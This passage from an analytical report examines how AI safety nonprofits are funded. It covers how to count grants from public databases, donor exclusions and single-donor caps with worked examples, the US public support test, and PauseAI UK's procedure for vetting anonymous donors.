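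Totals from other funders need the same care. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported on 16 months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds. The heading gives total grants as $12.6 million, but the figures below it are $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid.

Multi-year grants can make a group's funding look unusually high in one year. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's record, lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 under September 2025, though it averages about $9.6 million a year. A charity's tax return may show the same spike, because American accounting rules can require the charity to record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year it was made.

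That grant also shows how much a database can add to a list of names. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* thanks "a diverse group of leading organizations" for their commitments in 2025 and names five principal supporters. If the total was less than $31 million, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 92% of it.

Searching only for a group's own name misses grants paid to its **fiscal sponsor**. A tax return that recorded the 2024 grant to Encode would list the March On Foundation as the recipient. Tallinn's $600,000 for Epoch AI, which Epoch lists on its own page, went to Rethink Priorities. Because sponsorships can end, a search has to cover both the sponsor and the group. IAPS's grants went to Rethink Priorities in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 row lists IAPS's own corporation.

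**Regrants**, which are grants a funder makes with money from another funder, inflate estimates for the whole field. Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) records $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding the two funds' grants together counts that money once when Tallinn gives it and again when the Long-Term Future Fund passes it on. Open Philanthropy also gave EA Funds $4,929,000 specifically for regranting. The total for a single group will be right, but the database will list the intermediary instead of the original donor.

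Funders also share grant rounds. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) covers a round on safety mechanisms built into computer chips. The round included $2.7 million from Tallinn and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, so a researcher who also used the institute's own records could count the $1 million twice. Crediting everything on the fund's list to Tallinn is equally wrong, particularly now that Moskovitz has joined.

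A similar mistake is possible with Coefficient Giving, which critics often equate with Moskovitz and Tuna. They supply most of its money, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly for global health. Its fund pages name only contributors who agree to be named.

Donor-advised funds make it hard to confirm a payment from tax records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its money in an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the foundation would appear as the giver. Some of its grants go through other donor-advised funds, and some through a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp. One donor's gifts can therefore appear under several names other than his own.

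Delays affect the most recent year. Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. It also groups similar grants. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* reproduces an entry that combines two grants into one total of $1,167,513, which makes it impossible to assign each grant to a year.

**Gifts to 501(c)(4)s** are the largest gap in the databases' coverage of political work. Some are listed, including Tallinn's to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Open Philanthropy's $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But a gift that an individual makes directly to a 501(c)(4) won't be in any database unless the donor discloses it. Large funders may also have more than one legal entity. InfluenceWatch notes that Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017 alongside a separate Open Philanthropy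 Action Fund, so a search of one organization's tax returns would not cover the other's grants.

### Why funders publish less than they used to

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was unusually open at first. In an early post, it complained that there was far too little public information about giving. It published in-depth accounts of most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default, as its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains.

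Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave the reasons in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. Writing for the public took a lot of time. Two blog posts on the case for funding work on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours, and they still gave only an outline. Public reactions rarely helped, because the useful criticism came from specialists. He also thought openness could do harm in contested areas, since opponents of a policy could learn a grantee's plans and prepare for them, and people hostile to the funder's goals might harass its staff.

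Karnofsky still wanted to list nearly every grant and to explain the organization's general thinking so that other philanthropists could learn from it. But he acknowledged that in rare cases even a grant's date, amount and recipient could be too sensitive to publish until the organization had worked out how to explain them.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* later made this a policy. Open Philanthropy published "almost all" grants and withheld some to protect grantees' safety, privacy or effectiveness. In 2023 it stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages.

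The practice changed again around the middle of 2025, when the organization stopped writing a short summary page for most grants. In November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and replaced its central database with separate ones for each fund. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew, and that openness remained one of its values but was no longer "the centerpiece of our identity".

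Someone checking a donor list will now find less explanation of what each grant was for, and searching will take longer. The basic facts are mostly still there, and the 226 AI grants that the bulletin counted came from the new fund databases. In its current policy, the funder promises "the vast majority" of grants, where it previously promised "almost all", but this difference in wording is too small to show that it now withholds more.

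Nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows how much it withholds, and the bulletin could not find a total for its unpublished AI safety grants. The missing grants are unlikely to be a random sample, because the argument that disclosure helps opponents applies most strongly to political advocacy. The public record is therefore probably less complete for groups that lobby than for groups that do technical research.

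The Long-Term Future Fund has been more precise about what it leaves out. In the 16 months to April 2023, 52 of its 327 grantees asked it not to publish a report on their grants. Those grants were worth $1.41 million, a little over a tenth of the money granted. EA Funds later stopped writing detailed payout reports and relied on the database instead, partly because the reports took so much time.

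Some large sources of money publish far less. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. The bulletin has no count of grants for either. Together they made up about a sixth of the giving in its table for 2025 and, by its rough forecasts, would make up about a quarter for 2026. A group that relied on Longview's clients could look almost unfunded to someone who searched only the public databases.

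## Refusing some donors and capping any one donor's share

A donor list can show that a group relies on one funder or takes money from the AI industry, but publishing it doesn't change either fact. Some groups therefore restrict which donations they accept. A source exclusion is a rule against taking money from a class of donors, such as AI companies or their executives. A single-donor cap limits the share of a group's income that one donor may supply. Exclusions are common among AI safety groups, but no such group appears to have published a numerical single-donor cap.

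### Which donors groups refuse

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies (those developing the most advanced models), but it accepts gifts from those companies' ordinary employees. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. It may also decline any gift that could compromise, or appear to compromise, its editorial independence.

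IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, described the same rule in an account of its funding under its former fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures. Both also refuse funding that they believe might compromise their independence, which leaves the decision to their own judgment. Public First Action, by contrast, has accepted money from Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, has the strictest rule on individual donors. According to its *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", whatever their rank. The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

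The case for treating executives and employees differently is that executives speak for the company and gain most directly from laws that favor it, while employees may disagree with their bosses. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political giving aligned with Anthropic's side rather than with their own leaders'. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside safety audits of AI companies. He told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that employees who give to AVERI "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

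This evidence weakens the idea that an employee's gift really comes from the employer. It doesn't settle O'Leary's question about competitors, because an OpenAI employee who supports Anthropic's political positions is still helping a competitor's side of the debate.

### Donors near the boundary

The wording of an exclusion matters most for people with a large stake in an AI company but no senior job there. The table applies four sets of rules to five kinds of donor. "Discretion" means the group could refuse the gift under its general independence clause but has no specific rule against it.

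| Donor | Encode | The Midas Project | IAPS and GovAI | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Refused | Refused | Refused | None accepted so far |
| Current executive | Refused | Refused | Discretion | Refused |
| Ordinary employee with large shareholdings | Allowed | Discretion | Discretion | Refused |
| Former executive who kept the shares | Not covered | Discretion | Discretion | Not covered |
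| Foundation whose wealth is AI stock | Not covered | Discretion | Discretion | Refused only if an employee directs the gift |

Former executives are easy to overlook, but those who keep their shares have the same financial interest as before they resigned. Even AVERI's position on them is unclear. Kahn reports donations from "current and former non-executive employees", which leaves out former executives. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, lists "non-executive employees and alums", which might include them. A group could remove the doubt by setting a waiting period after a donor leaves, or by asking about shares instead of job titles.

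A rule based on rank can miss **employees with large shareholdings**, because an early engineer may own far more of a company than an executive who joined last year. There will soon be more of these donors. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Encode's rule would stop a co-founder who still runs the company from giving directly, but its published wording does not mention a foundation set up by the co-founder.

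METR has tightened its donor rules over time. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in an appeal for donations that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current ban is simpler to explain and harder to get around, but it excludes many people who understand METR's work and can afford to support it. In the same appeal, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring because it had to compete with AI companies' pay.

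The restriction also applies only to donations. METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI companies' models, for its tests and research. An evaluator needs access to the models, and METR discloses the arrangement, but the same usage would cost a paying group real money.

Foundations whose wealth is AI stock are the hardest case, because they include some of the field's main funders. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and had been a nonvoting observer on its board. The newspaper expected his stake to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026.

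Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, cited this investment to argue that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held Anthropic stock that had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that METR's funders depended on that stock.

His conclusion doesn't follow, even if his figures are right. METR names more than a dozen supporters, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The list is incomplete, and some of Moskovitz's money could have reached METR through the pooled funds and recommended grants it mentions. But an Anthropic shareholder can fund work that the company would dislike. Moskovitz's recommended grant to PauseAI, for example, would support a campaign to halt the development of Anthropic's most powerful products.

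A milder version of the argument is more convincing. If a funder's wealth rises and falls with AI stocks, its grantees' budgets may too. Donors with AI fortunes can also shape the field without pressuring anyone, by choosing which groups to support. The best-funded groups may then be those whose proposals AI companies can accept.

None of the published exclusions specifically addresses investors. Encode, for instance, refuses money from executives of frontier AI companies but accepts it from Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Elon Musk funded the Future of Life Institute's first research grants soon after its founding in 2014. The institute's current rule lists his company, SpaceXAI, but leaves unclear whether the institute would accept a personal gift from him.

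Refusing all donations from AI wealth would close these gaps, but few groups could afford to do so. It could rule out both Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, which together account for nearly everything on Epoch AI's donor list. Groups could instead ask each large donor about AI holdings and publish the total share of their income that comes from donors with such holdings, much as Transluce does for donations from OpenAI and Anthropic employees.

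Rules on government money vary as well. The Future of Life Institute takes none, while METR accepts support from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. CFG does not accept "primary" funding from governments or corporations, but it can still accept smaller amounts. It lists the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, as a supporter of one of its programs. Because CFG gives no numerical threshold for "primary" funding, outsiders can't tell when government or corporate support would reach it.

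Refusing a company's donations also does not stop it from having influence through people. While GovAI was refusing corporate donations, its advisory board chair, Allan Dafoe, was head of long-term AI strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. GovAI disclosed the overlap and asked people with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to stay out of the relevant decisions. Those with strong conflicts also had to keep their opinions to themselves.

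### The missing cap

GovAI refused corporate money but still depended on one donor. It said that "the majority" of its funding so far had come from Open Philanthropy. Such dependence is common in the field, and Epoch AI relies on Open Philanthropy even more heavily.

The closest thing to a numerical cap on one donor's share at an AI safety group is METR's old 50% limit, but it applied to all AI company employees together, so one foundation could have supplied the other half. Brundage wrote at AVERI's launch in January 2026 that no donor made up a majority of its funding, which then stood at $7.5 million, but that statement does not commit AVERI to refusing a larger gift later.

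A group that wants a working example of a cap has to look outside the field, to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* explains that one person or entity may cover no more than 20% of its projected operating expenses each year. GiveWell gives anything above that to global health programs. Its operating budget was $18.8 million in 2023, which implies a limit of about $3.8 million per donor. Because the limit depends on planned spending, GiveWell can calculate it before the year's donations arrive.

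GiveWell set an earlier cap of this kind in 2013, when it decided that Good Ventures, the foundation of the donors who now dominate AI safety funding, should be asked for no more than 20% of GiveWell's operating budget. The project that later became Open Philanthropy was then a small part of GiveWell, but by 2015 it accounted for about half of operating expenses. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) raised the limit for that half to 50%, which brought the combined limit to about 35% of the budget (half of 20% plus half of 50%). A board that sets a cap can loosen it when it becomes difficult to keep, so a group that adopts one should announce any change.

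### What a cap would cost

Most people would probably expect a cap to apply to income, and the calculation then has a catch. Let *R* be the income from everyone else, *D* the large donor's gift and *k* the cap. The donor's share has to satisfy:

*D* ÷ (*R* + *D*) ≤ *k*

Solving for *D* gives the most that the donor may contribute:

*D* ≤ *kR* ÷ (1 − *k*)

PauseAI has listed about €715,000 in gifts since 2023, including about €423,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Under a 25% cap, it could accept only about €97,000 from the institute, because the €292,000 from other donors would have to make up the other 75% of the total. PauseAI would have to turn down about €326,000, or 46% of all the money on its list. The limit is lower than a quarter of the original €715,000, which is €179,000, because reducing the institute's gift also reduces the total, and €179,000 would be 38% of what remained.

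| Cap | Most the institute could give | Money PauseAI would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | €73,000 | €350,000 |
| 25% | €97,000 | €326,000 |
| One third | €146,000 | €277,000 |
| 50% | €292,000 | €131,000 |

To keep the whole gift under a 25% cap, PauseAI would need about €1.27 million from other donors, which is three times the gift and €977,000 more than those donors gave.

These figures apply the cap to total donations over the whole period. An annual cap would be much tighter. If the other donors gave about €97,000 a year, the institute could give only about €32,000 a year, and PauseAI would need 13 years to accept the gift in installments.

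### The public support test

American tax law discourages charities from relying on one donor, though it doesn't cap donations. It treats every 501(c)(3) as a private foundation unless the organization qualifies as a public charity. Private foundations face much stricter regulation, according to the newsletter Nonprofit Issues. Advisers call it "tipping" when a large gift turns a public charity into a private foundation.

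Many charities avoid this by passing the public support test. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) require at least one third of a charity's support, measured over five years, to come from the general public, government bodies and other public charities. One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support. In the IRS's example, that limit is $12,000, so only that much of a foundation's $80,000 gift counts as public support. The other $68,000 still counts toward total support, which makes the one-third target harder to reach.

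Suppose a charity has one large donor who supplies *s* percent of its support, and everyone else gives less than 2% each. Its public share is everyone else's money plus the 2% that counts from the large donor:

(100 − *s*) + 2 ≥ 33⅓

The large donor can therefore supply up to about 69%. If other donors also give more than 2%, part of their money does not count and the limit is lower.

A charity that gets less than one third of its support from the public can still qualify with 10%, which by the same calculation would let one donor supply 92%. It must also show that it keeps seeking wider support and that it is public in character. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a board that represents the broad interests of the public rather than the private interests of a few donors counts in the charity's favor. This factor addresses who controls a group more directly than any percentage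 does.

Passing the test is weak evidence of independence because the test has generous exceptions. A new charity doesn't have to pass it in its first five years, and charities can leave out certain "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts from people with no connection to them. Grants from most other public charities count in full, so a group could get nearly all its money from one such funder and still pass. The test doesn't apply to 501(c)(4)s, although they do much of the lobbying that prompts questions about donors.

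### Donors who are linked

A cap works only if the group can tell when donors are connected. Four relatives could each give 25%, or one person could give through a company, a foundation and a donor-advised fund. The IRS deals with part of this problem by treating a donor, the donor's spouse, certain other relatives and the entities they control as one person. Public Counsel (2025), a legal aid organization, notes that money from a public charity loses its exemption from the 2% limit if the original donor earmarked it for the group that received it. A group could write both rules into its own cap.

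Looser ties between donors would remain. PauseAI could soon have both the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn, one of the institute's five directors, as major donors. One board seat gives influence but not control, so they would probably count as two donors under a rule like the IRS's, though a critic who thinks a small circle funds the whole movement would count them as one.

The choice can make a large difference to the result. Epoch AI lists $600,000 from Tallinn and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate sources. If Epoch had applied a 25% cap to all the donations on its list and counted the two separately, it could have accepted about $737,000 of Coefficient Giving's $47.8 million. If it treated them as one donor, they too would exceed the cap, because the total would now be so much smaller. When two donors are both at the limit, each may give:

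*kR* ÷ (1 − 2*k*)

Here *R* is the $965,000 from everyone else, so each could give $482,500. Epoch's listed donations would fall from $50.1 million to $1.93 million. Moskovitz began giving through the fund in 2026, so some of its recent money may need to be counted with Coefficient Giving's instead.

### Why caps favor established groups

The formula makes the largest allowed gift proportional to a group's income from other donors. With a 25% cap, a group that raises €10 million from other donors can accept €3.3 million from one more donor. A group with PauseAI's other income can accept €97,000, and a new group with no other income can accept nothing. A strict cap would stop most organizations from accepting their first large grant.

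A cap would also favor founders with good connections. AVERI could report several substantial donors at its launch, but Brundage had spent seven years at OpenAI and was well known in the field. An adversarial group like The Midas Project has fewer potential sources for a second or third large donation. The cap could therefore do the most damage to the groups most willing to confront AI companies.

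A group can soften a cap by phasing it in, as the tax rules do with a five-year exemption. Matching pledges have a similar effect to a cap but don't force a group to give up money it already has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's dollar-for-dollar pledge to IAPS in effect capped the fund's share of that part of the budget at 50%. The donor enforces the limit, and the group has a reason to find new supporters.

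GiveWell passes on the excess above its cap, but an advocacy group would find this harder to copy. GiveWell exists partly to direct money to other charities, and between 2018 and 2023 it moved more than $140 million into grants under its cap and a related limit on reserves. If PauseAI passed €326,000 to an allied campaign, its accounts would look more balanced, but the same donor would still fund just as much of the movement.

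## Accepting donors who will not be named publicly

Some donors will give only if the group keeps their names private. Exclusions and caps then do little to reassure outsiders, who can't check an unnamed donor against them. PauseAI UK has published an unusually full defense of accepting such gifts. Its director, Joseph Miller, writes that he would prefer fully public accounts, but that a large share of the group's potential funding depends on donors staying publicly anonymous.

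PauseAI UK is not in a strong position to turn money down. PauseAI's global body covered the UK group's costs until mid-2026. Miller then had to raise about £100,000 a year independently, and at one point reported about £5,000 from individuals. In an appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK wrote that it had enough money to last around three months, even at minimal spending.

### Why the group insists on knowing

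Miller accepts keeping a donor's name from the public, but rejects arrangements in which the group doesn't know the name either.

Staff who don't know who a donor is can't try to please that person, but nobody can verify that they don't know. A group with an embarrassing backer could pretend not to know who it was, and even the board couldn't be sure that the director hadn't learned the name privately. Groups also have legal reasons to ask who a donor is, because they may not take money from people under sanctions. Miller adds that it would be embarrassing to discover later that OpenAI had been the secret backer.

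The same reasoning should rule out some gifts from donor-advised funds. If the account holder asks the sponsor to withhold their name from the recipient, PauseAI UK can't run its checks on the person who chose to give.

The checks are meant to answer the suspicion that PauseAI UK is "astroturf", a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement while serving a hidden backer. Miller lists five backers a skeptic might imagine. The last column of the table below gives the question in PauseAI UK's procedure that seems most likely to expose each one.

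| Imagined backer | What the backer would want | Relevant question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor in one AI company | Protests aimed at a competitor | AI holdings |
| AI company | Regulation that suits it and hampers rivals | Source of funds, third parties |
| Investor betting against AI shares | Lower share prices | AI holdings |
| Investor who owns AI shares | Higher prices, from publicity about how powerful AI is | AI holdings |
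| Foreign government | Stricter rules for Britain than for itself | Third parties, foreign powers |

### The procedure

For a donation above £1,000, PauseAI UK collects the donor's name, email address and country of residence. It then runs a quick search to see whether the donor is under sanctions, notorious, or a "politically exposed person". That term usually means someone whose prominent public post creates a risk of corruption, or a close relative or associate of such a person.

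Miller thinks only sums above £10,000 really need checking. He asks for basic details from £1,000 so that he can tell when one person's smaller gifts add up to more than £10,000. A donor could still avoid all questions by splitting a large sum into gifts below £1,000. For example, someone could give £50,949 in 51 gifts of £999, although a small staff would probably notice.

Donors who give more than £10,000 must also state:

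- their nationality
- the name on the account the payment will come from
- where the money came from, such as savings from a career or the sale of a company
- whether they are acting for, or funded by, a third party or foreign power
- whether they will remain solvent after making the gift
- whether they have major financial interests related to AI, apart from diversified holdings such as index funds

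The question about solvency protects the group as well as the donor, because creditors can sometimes recover gifts from someone who later goes bankrupt.

A large AI holding does not usually disqualify a donor. Miller is concerned about holdings that could push the group toward a particular strategy, such as campaigning against Anthropic but not OpenAI. If a donor has such a holding, the board must make sure the gift is unrestricted, meaning the donor has not limited what the money can be spent on, and the group must return the gift if the donor tries to influence strategy.

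The board then decides whether to accept the gift. It applies the same process to donor advisers, the people and institutions who tell wealthy donors where to give. Miller considered treating an adviser's influence as the donor's private business, but decided against it because some advisers can get almost anything they recommend funded by someone in their network. A bad actor in that position would be as worrying as a bad donor. Few groups' donor rules mention advisers, although advisers such as Longview Philanthropy steer large sums.

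All of this depends on honest answers, because PauseAI UK does not commit to asking for bank statements, tax records or proof of holdings. The questions should work well on an honest donor with a conflict of interest they haven't thought about. But a company that wanted to fund protests against a rival could send the money through a friendly individual, who would answer "no" to the question about third parties.

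### A £50,000 gift from an engineer

Suppose an engineer named Marsh works in the London office of an AI company and wants to give PauseAI UK £50,000. She has just sold some of her shares in the company and still owns £600,000 worth. She asks Miller to keep her name private because she is worried about her job.

METR takes no donations from employees of leading AI companies, so it would have to refuse a donor who works at one. PauseAI UK would consider accepting her donation. Miller thinks it is at least plausible that some jobs at AI companies help the cause, and he wouldn't stop well-meaning people from supporting it, whatever he thought of their employer.

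Marsh gives her name, email address and country, and the search finds nothing. Because the gift is above £10,000, she also answers the longer list of questions. She says that she is British, that the money came from selling shares and will be sent from her own account, that she is not giving on anyone else's behalf, and that she can afford the gift. She also has to declare her remaining £600,000 of shares, because they are in one company and not a diversified fund.

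Miller worries about holdings like hers. If PauseAI UK organized protests against her employer's main competitor, her shares might rise in value. The board therefore accepts the £50,000 only as an unrestricted gift, and the public learns nothing about it.

Six months later, Marsh emails Miller to suggest a protest outside the competitor's office. If the board sees this as an attempt to influence strategy, the group must return her £50,000. But that is about half a year's budget, and the group has probably spent it on salaries. Three months' reserves, at £100,000 a year, would be only £25,000. The promise to return a gift is therefore hard to keep unless the group sets aside part of each conditional gift or accepts it in installments.

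Marsh may also not have intended the email as pressure, since supporters of a campaign often suggest targets. The board would have to decide whether her idea was a volunteer's suggestion or a donor's pressure, and it would have a strong financial reason to treat it as a suggestion.

### How independent the board is

PauseAI UK had four board members when it published the policy: Miller; Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI's global body; David Wood, an author who chairs the London Futurists; and Jonathan Bostock, who researches AI alignment at Arcadia Impact. All are long-standing PauseAI members. Miller reports that he is the only board member who has ever been paid for PauseAI work.

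Miller's salary depends on the group's income. Meindertsma is not paid, but PauseAI still lists him as the contact for the Dutch foundation, which paid the British group's bills until mid-2026. Every large gift to PauseAI UK makes the group less likely to need that help again. Only Wood and Bostock, half the board, have no obvious institutional stake in accepting the money. The policy has no voting rule and does not require a member with a conflict to step aside.

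Whether this is good enough depends on what an outsider suspects. Miller chose committed members because he sees the danger as a donor pulling PauseAI UK away from the people it claims to represent. Longtime campaigners are well placed to notice if the group suddenly spares one company. But someone who suspects the whole movement of serving a few rich donors has little reason to trust four of its members.

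Miller also answers that skeptics should come to an event and meet the volunteers. Meeting them would be decent evidence that the members are sincere, but it wouldn't show who pays for the staff, and sincere volunteers can follow a strategy without knowing that a donor shaped it.

### Reasons for anonymity and its costs

Miller gives five reasons why a legitimate donor might not want to be named publicly. An AI company might punish an employee for giving. A donor who also supports political candidates might fear that an AI industry super PAC will attack them in revenge. Some donors also fund think tanks or lobbyists who don't want to be associated with street protest. Others want to avoid requests from other nonprofits in the field, or value their privacy.

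Anonymity is hardest to defend when it protects the reputation of a think tank that the donor also funds. If one person pays for both a protest group and a moderate think tank, a legislator who hears from both may assume they are independent of each other. Critics of the movement's funding complain about this. Anonymity in this case withholds a fact that the think tank's audience would want to know, whereas a donor who fears losing her job is asking only for protection from harm.

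Requests from other nonprofits are a nuisance, but a donor can ignore them. A donor's wish for privacy deserves more weight if they give £2,000 than if they supply half the budget and could force the group to close by withdrawing their support.

The main drawback Miller acknowledges is that outsiders have to trust the board. He also finds it "a bit embarrassing" that supporters of a pause won't say so publicly, because the group wants people to see a pause as common sense, and secrecy makes the idea look fringe.

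Miller also has to keep quiet about who turned him down, because the field has so few large donors that someone could identify an anonymous one by elimination. If there are ten plausible donors and he confirms that eight have given nothing, only two are left. Public grant databases make the guessing easier, since anyone can cross off funders that list their grants. Fundraising advisers usually start by asking which donors a group has already tried, and Miller can't tell them.

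### Do donors face retaliation?

The evidence of reprisals against AI safety donors is much thinner than the record the NAACP brought to the Supreme Court.

The best evidence about employers suggests that they do not retaliate against donors. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. Its creators set it up partly to counter Leading the Future, a political network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that under his own name and explained his reasons to WIRED. His known gifts to two super PACs and three candidates came to at least $428,000.

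Fearn describes no reprisal against any of them. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that employees were free to donate in a personal capacity. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, took the gifts as a sign that staff felt able to "flatly oppose" their leaders.

These donors may not be typical. They chose to give to a super PAC, where the law requires disclosure, so they don't include people who were too afraid to be named. Supporting a candidate who wants safety rules is also milder than funding a campaign to halt their employer's main work. And a missed promotion would be hard for a reporter to detect.

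In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety and, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended its decision. The dispute did not concern donations, but it could reasonably make someone in Marsh's position more cautious.

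The clearest case of a named donor pulling back comes from the other side of the debate. Brockman and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future and had given $25 million by the end of June. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a New York Times report that, after an intense backlash, Brockman would not fulfill the pledge. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. Publicity may therefore have cost Leading the Future up to $25 million.

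People who favor disclosure would call that accountability, since Brockman is a powerful executive and his employees had a right to object. But the example also supports Miller's point that public donors sometimes stop giving.

#### Attacks on candidates

Super PACs do attack candidates over AI. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and narrowly lost a congressional primary in 2026. Fearn reports that groups on his side spent more than $19 million. But Bores's own legislation had made him a target, and nothing suggests that the network chose him because one of his donors also supported a protest group. The network may also be less able to punish anyone now. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that it reported no new donations in the quarter to September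 30.

#### Pressure from government

AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'* describes White House anger at Trump donors for supporting a new $100 million Silicon Valley political committee that also helped Democrats. These donors, too, were from the tech industry and were not AI safety advocates, but the episode shows that an administration may take an interest in who funds a political group.

A more serious possibility is that the government will use the tax system against nonprofits it dislikes. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on September 2 asked the Treasury and the IRS about a New York Post report that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organizations. It named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, among others, but no AI safety group. According to the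 Post, officials wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The letter also cites a December 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general ordered law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists".

Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, the two Democratic senators who signed the letter, were relying on a press report and asking whether the plan existed. Federal law bars senior officials from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer. The IRS's chief executive had testified earlier in the year that the agency never acted on the president's remarks about his opponents. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) explains that a revocation must survive an examination, an independent appeal and federal court.

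Even if the plan is real, an American charity would do little to protect its donors from it by keeping their names off its website, because it already reports the large donors' names to the IRS on Schedule B. PauseAI UK has no American tax exemption to lose.

#### Fear without a confirmed case

Some of the fear of retaliation is well documented, even in cases where there is little evidence of retaliation itself. In October 2025, after the accusations by Sacks and OpenAI, many nonprofit leaders would speak to reporters only if they weren't named, to protect their groups from retaliation, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

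Publicity may also have frightened donors away from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that promoted its own model legislation. When the group was running out of money, a forum commenter who works in government relations wrote that coverage by Politico and others had tied AI safety groups to their funders and raised the risk to prominent donors. The commenter knew the group's director but did not know whether the coverage had changed any funder's decision. Another person in the discussion thought funders' AI investments might be a factor, but wasn't confident either. Publicity is a plausible explanation, but no funder confirmed it in the discussion.

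This evidence supports anonymity more for an employee like Marsh, who could lose her job if her employer learned one fact, than for a philanthropist whose grants are already public.

### Ways to disclose more without naming everyone

Between full disclosure and PauseAI UK's policy, a group has several options, and it can combine them.

One option is to **name the donor after a delay**. Before Marsh gives, PauseAI UK could agree with her to publish her name a year after she leaves her employer, or after five years at the latest. A legislator voting next month would not learn her name in time, but a reporter could eventually compare the date of her gift with the group's choice of targets. That prospect gives both Marsh and the board a reason to behave well. The delay would not satisfy a donor who wants permanent privacy, and Marsh's next employer might dislike PauseAI just as much.

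The group could also **publish amounts and categories without names**. For example, it could report that one employee of an AI company, with shares in that company, supplied between 40% and 60% of its income. Readers would then know about the group's dependence on one donor and her financial interest, which matter more to most of them than Marsh's identity. They still wouldn't know which company she worked for, so they couldn't check whether the group was treating it leniently. Naming the company would solve this but might expose her if only a few of its engineers were known to sympathize with PauseAI. Transluce's percentages for OpenAI and Anthropic employees avoid this risk because they combine several donors.

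A **limit on anonymous income** would work with either option. Transparify's four-star standard allows no more than 15% of funding from anonymous donors. If Marsh's £50,000 were the only anonymous gift, PauseAI UK would need about £283,000 from named donors to meet that limit:

£50,000 × 85 ÷ 15 ≈ £283,000

That is nearly three times its annual budget, so a group this size could not both adopt the limit and keep her gift. With £50,000 from named donors, it could accept only about £8,800 anonymously. The group could still publish its current percentage of anonymous funding and lower it as it grew.

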